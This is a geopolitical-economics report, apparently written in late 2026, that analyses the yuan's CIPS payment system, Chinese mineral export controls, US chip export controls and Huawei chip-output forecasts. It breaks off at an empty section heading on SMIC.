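China's alternative to dollar clearing is the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, or CIPS, which opened in 2015. It carries payment instructions, as SWIFT does, and also settles the payments, as CHIPS does in New York. A bank can join as a direct member, or as an indirect member that connects through a direct one. The Atlantic Council's *Dollar Dominance Monitor* lists 193 direct and 1,573 indirect members in December 2025. By the end of August 2026, there were 211 direct and 1,642 indirect members, and about 5,300 banks in 192 countries were sending payments through the system, according to People's Daily Online (2026).

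| Indicator | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan's share of payments on SWIFT | 4.7% (July 2024) | 3.3% (August 2026) |
| Dollar's share of payments on SWIFT | About 48% (February 2026) | 52.1% (August 2026) |
| Yuan's share of trade finance | 7.0% (June 2025) | 7.0% (June 2026) |
| Currency trades with yuan on one side | 7% (2022) | 8.5% (April 2025) |
| China's goods trade settled in yuan | 13% (2019) | 30% (2026) |
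| Payments through CIPS | 180 trillion yuan (all of 2025) | 183 trillion yuan (January to October 2026) |

The yuan's share of payments on SWIFT fell especially fast in the year to February 2026, from 4.33% to 2.74% (Childress, *China Cannot Afford to Use Its Alternative to the Dollar*, 2026). By August it had partly recovered, to 3.26% (Voronoi, *Charted*, 2026). But these figures cover only messages sent through SWIFT, and Benn Steil argues in *What the Iran War Tells Us About the Dollar's Vulnerability* that yuan payments have been moving to CIPS, China's own payment system, to escape American sanctions.

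CIPS volumes can't confirm this. They rose only from about 175 trillion yuan in 2024 to 180 trillion in 2025, according to figures in Boundary Advisors' *The Long March of the Renminbi*. But if a bank already settled its payments in CIPS and stopped sending the instructions over SWIFT, the SWIFT figure would fall without the CIPS figure rising. FXC Intelligence says a large proportion of CIPS payments still rely on SWIFT messages, so many payments are counted in both figures, and losing access to SWIFT would still disrupt them.

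Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, estimates the yuan's share of world payments at 6 to 7%, counting CIPS and transfers inside banks' own systems, according to EconoTimes' *PBOC Governor Says Yuan Ranks Third Under Broader Payment Measure* (2026). This figure allows a fair comparison with the dollar and the euro only if he also counted transfers of those currencies inside banks.

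Growth in CIPS picked up in 2026. ifeng's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026) cites a Bloomberg calculation of 182.8 trillion yuan in the first ten months, which is about 22% above the average pace of 2025. Much of this is not payment for goods. A Goldman Sachs report cited by ifeng puts bond investment at 46% of cross-border yuan transactions. In Shanghai, trade and direct investment made up only 2.3 trillion of the 20.4 trillion yuan that crossed the border in the first half of 2026, according to figures in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai's cross-border RMB business tops 20 trillion yuan in H1* (2026).

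Trade finance seems to be the best measure of whether suppliers accept yuan, though it covers letters of credit and similar bank instruments and leaves out suppliers who ship goods and send an invoice. SWIFT put the yuan's share at 7.00% in June 2026, almost unchanged from the 7.02% that Trade Treasury Payments' *Renminbi retains sixth spot in global currency rankings* gives for June 2025. The dollar still had 82.5%.

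The yuan has gained most clearly in currency trading. According to CSDS (2025), a research centre in Brussels, it was on one side of 4% of trades in 2016 and 7% in 2022, when the dollar was on one side of 88%. By April 2025 the yuan's share had reached 8.5%. But Robert Greene (2026), in *The Hormuz Conflict and the Limits of Renminbi Internationalization*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, finds that the dollar was on the other side of 96% of institutional yuan trades in 2025, up from 94% in 2022. Trades between the yuan and currencies other than the dollar are therefore only about 0.3% of the market. A Malaysian company changing yuan into ringgit will usually go through dollars, at a bank that needs access to them.

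China's own payments have changed the most. The yuan is now the leading currency in its cross-border payments, according to the central bank report that ifeng cites. In goods trade, the part that matters for supplies, the yuan's share has grown by about 2.5 percentage points a year since 2019. At that pace it would reach half in about 2034. In Shanghai the share rose by only one point in the first half of 2026, so reaching half could take much longer.

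China's dollar reserves are harder to track because Beijing rarely says which currencies make up its total reserves of more than $3 trillion. American records show China's holdings of US government bonds falling from about $1.3 trillion in 2013 to under $800 billion in 2025, but they don't include bonds that China holds through custodians in places such as Belgium. About half of China's foreign debt was already in yuan by 2024. Sales of "dim sum" bonds, yuan bonds sold outside the mainland, were 47% higher by late June 2026 than a year earlier, according to CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council. Foreign companies sell these bonds too, so the increase doesn't measure how much dollar debt China has replaced. If China held fewer dollars in its reserves, Washington could freeze less of its money in a crisis, but Huawei would find it no easier to buy chemicals.

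### The Hormuz conflict as a test of the yuan

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran gave China about as good a chance to expand the yuan's use as it could hope for. Iran reportedly charged ships tolls in yuan to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and it considered letting oil through only if the buyer paid in yuan. Officials in the United Arab Emirates warned Washington that they might have to use yuan for oil if they ran short of dollars.

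CIPS handled a record average of 920.5 billion yuan a day in March, nearly 50% more than in February. Steil points out that shares in the company that controls the Bank of Kunlun, a sanctioned Chinese bank that specialises in Iranian business, rose at the same time. CIPS volume and the share price both fell after the ceasefire of 7 April. Steil interprets this as payments moving out of the dollar to avoid American sanctions and then moving back.

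Greene thinks financial trading explains part of the jump, because Hong Kong's systems for clearing dollars and euros also carried 31% and 26% more in March than in February. But Greene compares monthly totals for Hong Kong with a daily average for CIPS, and February was a short month that included the Lunar New Year, so the Hong Kong increases partly reflect March's extra working days. Compared with the same months of 2025, which avoids this problem, CIPS was up 20% in March and 5% in May by FXC Intelligence's figures, so the war probably added roughly 15% for a few weeks.

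Greene's other evidence is stronger. Most yuan payments outside the mainland go through a separate Hong Kong system, which handled over three times as much as CIPS in 2025. From March to June 2026, its volume was 7% lower than a year earlier and 24% lower than in 2024. The Gulf also used little yuan for trade to begin with. Only 18% of the yuan that moved between China and the Middle East in 2024, about $27 billion, paid for trade. That is less than a tenth of the value of China's goods trade with the six Gulf monarchies.

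Iran still wanted dollars despite heavy American sanctions. The Atlantic Council's *Inside Tehran’s toll booth* explains that the yuan China pays for Iranian oil stays in controlled accounts, where Iran can use it mainly for Chinese goods and contractors. According to reports that Greene cites, Iran has given up as much as 30 to 50% of the oil's market price to get dollars and euros, which it can spend more freely.

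Greene concluded in July that the conflict hadn't lastingly changed how people use the yuan, but later figures make this less certain. In *China is coming, slowly, for the dollar*, Hoffman (2026) reports Atlantic Council data, published in October, that show record daily volume on CIPS in August. Hoffman judges that the spring spike now looks like a small but permanent gain. The record could also come from bond trading, so it doesn't refute Greene's view of oil and the Gulf.

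### Why capital controls keep the yuan from replacing the dollar

An exporter with dollars it doesn't need yet can easily invest them in American bonds or shares. In mid-2025 foreigners held nearly $34 trillion of American shares and long-term debt. They held only about $1 trillion of mainland Chinese shares and bonds, because Beijing limits how freely money can enter and leave the country. Zhou Xiaochuan, a former governor of China's central bank, says foreigners therefore tend to buy yuan shortly before a payment and avoid holding them.

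Beijing could lift the limits, but it would give up some control over the exchange rate and the banking system. *The logic of partial RMB internationalization* (2025) calls the Communist Party's reluctance to do this the main barrier to a fully international yuan. Chinese savers might also move a lot of money abroad, as they did in 2015 and 2016. Foreigners can withdraw their money too; they sold mainland bonds for eleven straight months up to March 2026 and reduced their holdings in the main bond market by nearly 30%.

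China has tried to make yuan available abroad without removing its capital controls. Its central bank has agreed to lend about $630 billion worth of yuan to other central banks through swap lines, but they had drawn only $16.4 billion in March 2026. Greene suspects that some of this lending keeps indebted countries paying their Chinese creditors.

This is a convincing argument that the yuan won't soon replace the dollar as a place to keep savings, but it applies less to a Chinese company buying goods from abroad. China is the largest source of imports for many countries, so suppliers there can spend their yuan on Chinese goods without holding it for long. China and Malaysia reportedly settled over 25% of their trade in their own currencies by late 2025. Petry (2025) argues in *A State-led Financial Empire* that Beijing is building channels it can control to reduce its exposure to American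 power, rather than trying to replace the dollar everywhere.

### Why power can shrink faster than market share

*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that the United States could lose much of its financial power while the dollar remains dominant. A country facing an American threat weighs what it would lose by obeying against what it would lose if cut off from American finance. The second loss depends on how much finance it could still get elsewhere. If the United States and its allies control 95% of the financial services a country buys abroad, a cut-off leaves it with 5%. If their share falls by about a tenth, to 85%, the country keeps 15%, three times as much.

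In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, being cut off from American and allied finance multiplies the effective price of foreign finance by (1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)), where ω is the share that the United States and its allies control and σ measures how easily users can replace one foreign provider with another. For finance they set σ at 1.78, which is low because a good substitute for a bank is hard to find. If the United States and its allies control 95% of foreign finance, a cut-off raises the price about 47-fold (20^1.28). If they control 85%, it raises the price about 11-fold.

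Users can also switch to domestic banks, so the harm rises less steeply than the price. The last column below uses the economists' fuller formula to show lost profits in a hypothetical country that spends a fifth of its finance budget abroad. The loss at 99% control is set to 100.

| Share the United States and its allies control | Price of foreign finance after a cut-off | Harm from the cut-off |
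|---|---|---|
| 99% | 366 times as high | 100 |
| 95% | 47 times | 60 |
| 90% | 19 times | 44 |
| 85% | 11 times | 35 |
| 80% | 8 times | 30 |

As control falls from 99% to 90%, the harm from a cut-off drops by more than half, and the next ten points of lost control reduce it much less. This supports the economists' claim that most of the damage to American power would come as a Chinese alternative grew from 1% to 10% of the market. The numbers give less support to their further claim that a 10% alternative lets a medium-sized country withstand much of the coercion, because a cut-off at 90% control still does almost half as much harm as at 99%.

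In the model, a provider counts as an alternative only if it will still serve the target after Washington makes its threat. The yuan's 3% or 7% share of world payments is therefore the wrong figure to look up in this table. A bank that belongs to CIPS but also clears dollars in New York will probably drop a sanctioned customer, so for this purpose it counts as an American provider. Several global banks have joined CIPS recently, according to a Peterson Institute analysis cited by ifeng. They extend its reach for ordinary trade, but they are the members least likely to handle a payment for a blocked company.

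The economists use Russia as their example. After 2014 it built its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. They think this helps explain why the 2022 sanctions did less damage than many people expected. Russia's trade payments were still slow and costly in 2026, so the alternative has reduced American pressure but not ended it. China's enormous banking system gives it a further advantage. In the economists' chart of American power over 14 countries, which uses 2019 data, the United States has the least power over China.

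### A channel good enough for technology firms

Suppose the Treasury blocks the Shenzhen server maker that owed a Malaysian supplier $10 million, and the server maker offers to pay in yuan. The server maker's bank sends the money through CIPS to a Chinese clearing bank in Kuala Lumpur, which credits the supplier's bank. The payment doesn't need to pass through an American bank in New York, but the supplier and its bank still have to fear secondary sanctions.

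CIPS, China's cross-border yuan payment system, is large enough to handle payments for all of the country's chip imports. China imported about $385 billion of chips in 2024, and CIPS is on course to carry about $33 trillion in 2026, so paying for them all in yuan would add just over 1% to its traffic. Chinese companies such as Huawei earn yuan at home, so they wouldn't run short of the currency as Russian banks did in early 2026. Russia and Iran have to earn yuan from China or borrow it.

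A Chinese company paying in yuan has to find a seller willing to accept it, and how hard that is depends on what the company wants to buy. Many firms sell ordinary chemicals, power units and memory chips, so the buyer needs to find only one that has little American business, a bank with equally little, and some use for yuan. Iran's oil trade shows that such a channel can carry tens of billions of dollars a year when the goods are easy to sell and Beijing tolerates the arrangement. Paying this way would be slow and expensive, but a technology company could probably accept that for parts that make up a small share of its costs.

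But if only two or three firms make a specialised chemical that SMIC needs, all of them probably have American customers and banks that use dollars, so an offer to pay in yuan won't reassure them. Washington's financial leverage over Chinese chipmaking is therefore likely to last longest for the few goods that export controls already restrict.

### Forecasts of the dollar's role

Most forecasters expect use of the dollar to decline slowly. Hung Tran of the Atlantic Council thinks new systems for paying in local currencies could reduce its use in cross-border payments over time, without necessarily threatening its role in reserves or lending. The dollar still makes up 58% of the world's foreign reserves, compared with about 2% for the yuan.

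Others expect faster change. In June, The Star's *As de-dollarisation trends persist, can the yuan take the euro's place?* (2026) raised the possibility of the yuan becoming the second most used currency in global settlements. The euro's share of SWIFT payments then fell to a record low of 20.82% in October, according to RIA Novosti's *Доля евро в расчетах через SWIFT достигла исторического минимума* (2026). That is still more than six times the yuan's share in August and about three times Pan's higher estimate. Grant's *Unseen Momentum Could Be Mounting Behind the Yuan* (2026) draws on the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff to argue that a credible challenge to the dollar may come sooner than expected.

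Joint projects with other countries have so far done little to reduce China's exposure to the dollar. At their summit in September 2026, the BRICS countries, a group that includes China, India, Russia and Brazil, said little about moving away from the dollar and presented local-currency payments as a way to cut costs. The digital-currency network mBridge, which connects China with Hong Kong, Thailand and two Gulf states, had carried $55 billion in total by November 2025, less than China's cross-border payment system, CIPS, moved in an average day.

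None of these forecasts covers how many foreign banks could serve a blocked Chinese company without fearing for their dollar business, which is what the company would most need to know. Washington has some influence over that number. Steil compares dollar sanctions to antibiotics, which breed resistance when overused. In a model by Clayton and colleagues, a dominant power can likewise gain by credibly limiting its threats, because other countries then have less reason to pay for alternatives. By that reasoning, Washington's 2026 threats against banks that handled Iranian oil money reduced the leverage it might later want over Huawei's suppliers.

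## Whether Washington can use its leverage in the face of Chinese retaliation

Fear of Chinese retaliation helped keep the Treasury from sanctioning China's banks in 2026, and it could also keep Washington from tightening its chip controls. China dominates the refining of rare earths, 17 metals used in products such as magnets and lasers, and it produces nearly all the world's gallium. A carmaker that can't get magnets may have to stop its assembly line within weeks, whereas a Chinese AI company that can't buy new Nvidia chips can keep using the ones it has. So the chip controls could remain effective for years, but Washington might be too worried about its mineral supply to make full use of them.

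### What China can withhold

The most important rare earth products are magnets. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium helps a magnet keep its strength when it gets hot, as in an electric car's motor or a missile. China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Refining matters more than mining because rare earths are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. Until 2025, even the main American mine, in California, sent most of its output to China for separation.

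Among other minerals, China's share is 99% for newly produced gallium and about 80% for natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

| Material | Main uses | Chinese control in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium, terbium and five other rare earths | Heat-resistant magnets, jet engine coatings | Every export needs a licence |
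| Holmium, erbium, thulium, europium, ytterbium | Lasers, optical fibre, displays | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| Gallium | Radar and radio chips, power supplies, LEDs | Ban on sales to America paused until 27 January 2027 |
| Germanium | Night-vision lenses, optical fibre, satellite solar cells | The same |
| Antimony | Ammunition, flame retardants, batteries | The same |
| Graphite | Batteries | Stricter checks on sales to America paused until 27 January 2027 |

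To get a licence, a Chinese exporter has to tell the Ministry of Commerce who the buyer is and how they will use the material. Officials can ask for more detail, approve a smaller shipment or delay the decision. Licensing is more flexible than a ban because Beijing can restrict supplies to one country or industry while denying that it is retaliating.

Suspending a ban also doesn't restore free trade. Chinese exporters have needed licences to ship gallium and germanium to any country since 2023. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a separate ban on selling goods with military uses to the American armed forces was never lifted.

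America needs only small amounts of some of these materials. It uses roughly 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year, plus what arrives inside imported wafers. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about 0.01% of GDP. A magnet shortage is more serious. Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week in May 2025 because it had run out of magnets. Carmakers gain nothing from denying AI chips to China, so they have a strong reason to press for a deal that restores the supply of magnets.

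### From the October controls to the truce

In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. This "affiliates rule" would have stopped listed Chinese companies from buying through their subsidiaries. Ten days later, on 9 October, China announced its broadest mineral controls so far. They added the five rare earths in the second row of the table, along with processing equipment and some battery materials.

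China also claimed control over goods made in other countries. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Chinese officials would have reviewed case by case any exports meant for advanced chips, the machines that make them, or AI with military uses. Washington had long restricted foreign-made goods bound for China in a similar way, through its foreign direct product rule, and TSMC and ASML now faced the prospect of needing Beijing's permission too.

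Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but on 30 October he and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea.

| What the United States gave up for a year | What China gave up for a year |
|---|---|
| The affiliates rule | The October mineral controls |
| Half of a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl | The ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to America |
| Port fees on Chinese ships | Its own port fees, and its refusal to buy American soybeans |

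This is the clearest case so far of Chinese retaliation undoing an American technology control. But the existing controls on chips and chipmaking machines survived, so it shows only that Beijing could block an extension of American policy.

The leaders extended the truce by two months when they met in Washington in September 2026, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). To carry out its part, Beijing extended the pause on the October controls on 9 November (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)) and the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban on 24 November (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)).

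The second of these is surprising, because Washington had issued its rule on remote access in between. The think tank IFP had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from data centres rented abroad. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. It could have retaliated just by letting the pause run out. Instead it extended the pause a few days early, and a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

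The Straits Times gives several reasons for this restraint. Xi wants stable relations with America before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China had "many options" left. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move went further.

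Beijing's restraint in November is therefore only weak evidence that Washington can tighten controls safely. Data centres that already have Chinese customers don't need licences until 17 February 2027, so both Chinese pauses run out before the rule takes full effect. Beijing can also extend the pauses by a few weeks at a time, so that Washington faces a deadline whenever it considers a new restriction.

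### How long other supplies would take

Chinese retaliation will lose much of its force once the United States and its allies can get these minerals elsewhere. Washington's ability to use its leverage therefore depends partly on how soon that happens, as well as on how quickly China advances in chips.

Gallium should be the quickest to replace. Refineries that turn bauxite into alumina already have gallium dissolved in their liquids and need only add equipment to extract it. Few refineries outside China did this, because Chinese gallium was cheap. In 2025 the aluminium company Alcoa and its partners planned a plant at an Australian refinery that would make about 100 tonnes a year, roughly five times America's annual use of gallium metal. Germanium comes largely from zinc refining, and Korea Zinc has announced a smelter in Tennessee that is meant to recover gallium, germanium and antimony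 from 2029.

Stockpiles could cover the interval. Even at $2,000 a kilogram, a year's supply of gallium metal for America would cost only $40 million. Smuggling also helps, because China's mineral export bans are as hard to enforce as America's controls on servers. After China banned antimony sales to the United States in December 2024, American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico jumped, though neither country mines much antimony.

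Replacing Chinese magnets will take longer, because a new supply needs a mine, a separation plant, a metal maker and a magnet factory. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia in 2025. That July the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which owns a rare-earth mine in California and planned to open a second magnet factory in 2028. The new factory would bring the company's capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, while China makes more than 200,000.

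Japan's experience suggests how slowly a country can reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. Japan was getting about 90% of its rare earths from China when China cut off supplies in 2010. It spent heavily on other suppliers, including Lynas, but still bought about 60% from China more than a decade later. This is partly because new suppliers can go bankrupt as soon as Chinese exports resume and prices fall. The Pentagon has addressed this risk for MP Materials by guaranteeing it a minimum price for ten years.

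Beijing faces the same dilemma over minerals that Washington faces over chips. Withholding them hurts its customers now but encourages investment in future competitors, while selling them keeps customers dependent. In that respect, a truce that lets China keep exporting minerals while retaining the threat to cut them off suits it rather well.

### Whose hold lasts longer

The dates below are estimates and assume that the governments involved keep spending.

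| What one side can withhold | How soon the other side feels it | When the other side can probably manage without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese gallium and germanium | Months | 2027 to 2029 |
| Chinese heavy rare earths and magnets | Weeks to months | Weapons by about 2028, most industry in the early 2030s |
| American AI chips | A year or more | After 2030 |
| EUV lithography machines | Years | Early to mid-2030s |

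American leverage probably lasts longer than China's, particularly over chipmaking machines, but China's takes effect sooner, which matters more in a confrontation. If each side cut the other off, American carmakers would be in trouble within months, and by then Chinese AI companies would have lost only a few months of new chips.

People who expect AI to be decisive by 2028 want Washington to use its leverage over chips as hard as it can in the next two years, which is when Chinese retaliation can do the most damage. From about 2030, Washington could tighten controls on chipmaking machines with less risk from retaliation. That would suit someone with Ding's timescale, provided the machines were still worth withholding.

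Beijing might also find something else to withhold by then, such as the simple chips that carmakers need, many of which pass through Chinese factories. After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of such chips in the Netherlands, Beijing stopped exports from the company's Chinese factory in October 2025. Carmakers on several continents ran short, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control.

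### Who decides American policy

Beijing has to judge whether Washington will carry out its threats and keep its promises, and events in November 2026 made both harder to judge. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick will apply it, and Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, notes that it gives him wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. Bessent had voiced differences with Lutnick over chip restrictions, but after Shenzhen he played them down, saying that everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions.

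Trump's instructions are mixed evidence on whether Washington can use its leverage. Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia over his relationship with Alice Huang of Megaspeed, whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Rhodium Group reports that Elon Musk and David Sacks both doubt that suspicion. Jensen Huang offered to come back, and Nvidia's chair said the board "does not intend" to let him (Nolan 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Trump publicly asked for his return on 22 November, and the board voted for it unanimously the next day. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said (Huamani and Madhani 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

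The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed the same day. Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but he told Nvidia to keep investigating its own compliance with export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that Beijing would see Huang's return as "a huge victory" because it meant Trump believed in selling technology to China whatever other officials wanted.

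If Wilder is right, Beijing has less reason to fear an American threat to cut off chips. It also has less reason to retaliate, since the president may soften the rule on his own. The confusion in Washington may therefore have helped keep China exporting the minerals.

Congress is pushing in the opposite direction. Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) reports that the House questioned Huang in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, and that the Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in its smuggling investigations. Democrats take over both houses in January, and their leaders have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration.

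Bills to tighten controls have support from both parties. *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings* (Hu and Liu, 2026) lists among their supporters the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, who says Huang's return makes such laws more urgent. Laws would make denial more credible because a president couldn't trade it away in negotiations, but that would also make bargaining harder.

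### Allies whose consent Washington needs

The MATCH Act would ban selling new immersion DUV machines to China and servicing those already there, and it would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). If they refused, Washington could impose the restrictions itself.

The Dutch government called the MATCH Act's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill might leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological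 advantage it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

Washington could probably force ASML to comply. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, so American export law applies to the machines. But Dutch officials know far more than American ones about what ASML ships and repairs, and they would have little reason to help enforce a law they regard as an insult. Coercion would also give ASML a reason to move work out of the United States over time.

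Japan's position is less public. The country restricted 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, nine months after the first American controls. Nikon also makes immersion machines, and it can buy its lasers from another Japanese company, so Washington has less leverage over it than over ASML. If Japan didn't join a ban, SMIC could turn to Nikon, though Nikon would struggle to replace ASML's output quickly.

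Japanese industry has a lot to lose from Chinese retaliation. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Toyota had privately warned officials in Tokyo that China might respond to new chip controls by cutting off minerals the company needs to make cars. China could weaken American leverage by threatening allies such as Japan and the Netherlands, even if it can't deter the United States directly.

The allies have been more willing to cooperate on supply, which is easier for them than giving up sales to China. On 15 November the United States and nine other governments signed a declaration on technology supply chains in San Francisco. Such cooperation could shorten the time needed to replace Chinese supplies.

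### What bargaining has bought

Access to American technology has been part of several deals with China since 2025. The first resulted from China's decision in April 2025 to require licences for exports of seven rare earths. Washington cut off China's access to chip-design software in May. By July, Chinese companies could buy the software again, Nvidia had permission to sell them H20 chips, and China was exporting more rare earths.

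| Date | What Washington gave | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Design software and H20 sales restored | More licences for rare earths |
| November 2025 | Affiliates rule suspended, tariffs cut | A year's pause in two sets of mineral controls, soybean purchases |
| January 2026 | Licences for H200s | A share of the revenue from the few chips sold |
| May 2026 | AI talks in Beijing | Nothing signed on AI, a pledge to buy Boeing jets |
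| September 2026 | Truce extended, tariff cuts proposed on $30 billion of Chinese goods | A channel for AI incidents, matching tariff cuts, coal purchases |
| November 2026 | No announced concession on chips | A spoken agreement on military AI |

In both 2025 deals, Washington used its technology controls mainly to regain minerals that China had been selling before the dispute, and it didn't get all of them back. Wu reports that nearly a year after the truce, the White House was still talking to Beijing about returning rare earth shipments to "appropriate levels". Neither deal limited what China could build with AI or how many chips it could make.

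The H200 was a poor concession to offer Beijing. Bessent complained after Shenzhen of a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Washington had approved the sales months earlier without asking for anything on AI in return, and Beijing then kept most of the chips out. Chinese companies want Blackwells much more, but Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line" against selling anything better than the H200.

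The talks on AI itself have produced little. The leaders discussed guardrails in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they agreed on the incident channel and on holding a dialogue about AI in November. According to Bessent, they then agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America noted that neither government included this agreement in a written statement.

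The promise resembles the one Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise requires either side to give up much, because no general wants to hand that decision to a machine, and neither includes a way to verify compliance. In the autumn of 2026, both governments also left the harder trade questions to the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

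### Whether controls help or hinder an agreement on AI

A serious agreement would have to limit something valuable, such as the size of training runs or the use of AI to improve itself. Critics think the controls make such an agreement harder to reach. Chinese officials treat American safety proposals as part of a campaign to hold China back, and each new restriction makes that reading more plausible. Beijing said the November rule broke an understanding between the two presidents, and if it believes this, it will doubt the value of another one.

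The controls also make inspection harder. Each side would need to know roughly how many chips the other had and what it was doing with them. A Chinese laboratory that trains on smuggled Nvidia chips can't show inspectors its data centre without revealing the chips. As Chinese companies move to Huawei's chips, American companies will also know less about what they are doing.

Supporters of the controls reply that China has no reason to accept limits while it thinks it can win, and that a large American lead would make mutual restraint attractive to Beijing and acceptable to Washington.

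Events in 2026 give each side of the debate a little support. The Shenzhen agreement came on the day the remote access rule took effect, so new controls don't rule out every agreement with Beijing. But Beijing has given up nothing of military or commercial value under pressure, and the United States doesn't yet have the wider lead that is supposed to change Beijing's mind.

The record can't show whether an American offer would work, because Washington hasn't made one. In Shenzhen, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Trump won't use American leverage to get limits on AI that he doesn't want.

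A president who wanted limits on the largest Chinese training runs could start by licensing Chinese companies to use American cloud services in return for accepting them. The cloud companies could check that customers kept to the limits. Beijing would surely ask for inspections of American data centres in turn, and it would still have the chips in its own data centres.

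## How earlier forecasts and earlier export controls turned out

Many forecasts of how long American leverage will last come from people who want to tighten or loosen the controls, and some of their older predictions can now be checked. American officials have tended to underestimate Chinese factories. Nvidia overstated the significance of Huawei's output, Chinese toolmakers promised machines years earlier than they could deliver them, and predictions of the end of the dollar's dominance were also premature.

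### Huawei's output in 2025

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Zafar reports the figure as a maximum in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. A month later the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited the figure in a letter to Lutnick. The committee argued that banning Nvidia's H20 was unlikely to send buyers to Chinese suppliers, because those suppliers couldn't match Nvidia's volume.

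Nvidia gave the government a much higher estimate. In a report that The Wire China has reviewed, the company said Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025. Nvidia had done no new modelling and relied on figures from think tanks, consultants and banks.

Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made 800,000.

| Forecast for 2025 | Chips | Compared with 800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June | 200,000 at most | A quarter |
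| SemiAnalysis, September | 805,000 | Almost the same |
| McGuire's middle case, December | 400,000 | Half |
| Nvidia | 1 million | A quarter too high |

Epoch's and SemiAnalysis's figures match, but that is only weak evidence that they are right, because researchers in this small field borrow from one another and Huawei hasn't published its own count. IDC's count of about 812,000 shipments is a better check.

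The Commerce Department's estimate looks less inaccurate if Kessler was counting only chips that China could make without the foreign silicon and memory Huawei relied on that year. That count would leave out chips that Chinese companies could still use, and Congress wanted to know the total.

McGuire had less excuse for a low figure because he was writing in December. He described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier. He also credited SemiAnalysis with a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 chips for 2025. The report by Patel and colleagues gives a nearly identical range as its forecast for 2026, assuming Huawei gets no more foreign high-bandwidth memory.

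Nvidia's estimate of the number of Huawei chips was closer than Kessler's, but Nvidia drew a worse conclusion, warning in its report that Huawei had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". McGuire calculated that 800,000 of Huawei's chips had only 5.3% of the computing power that Nvidia produced that year. With 200,000 chips, the share would have been about 1.3%. Kessler was therefore right that Huawei was far behind, despite being off by a factor of four on the number of chips.

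SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign memory. Epoch's figures imply 990,000, but 750,000 of those use a slower kind of memory that SemiAnalysis had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models. SemiAnalysis was right about how little high-bandwidth memory China would produce, but it didn't expect Huawei to design a chip that could do without it.

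### SMIC at 7 nanometres

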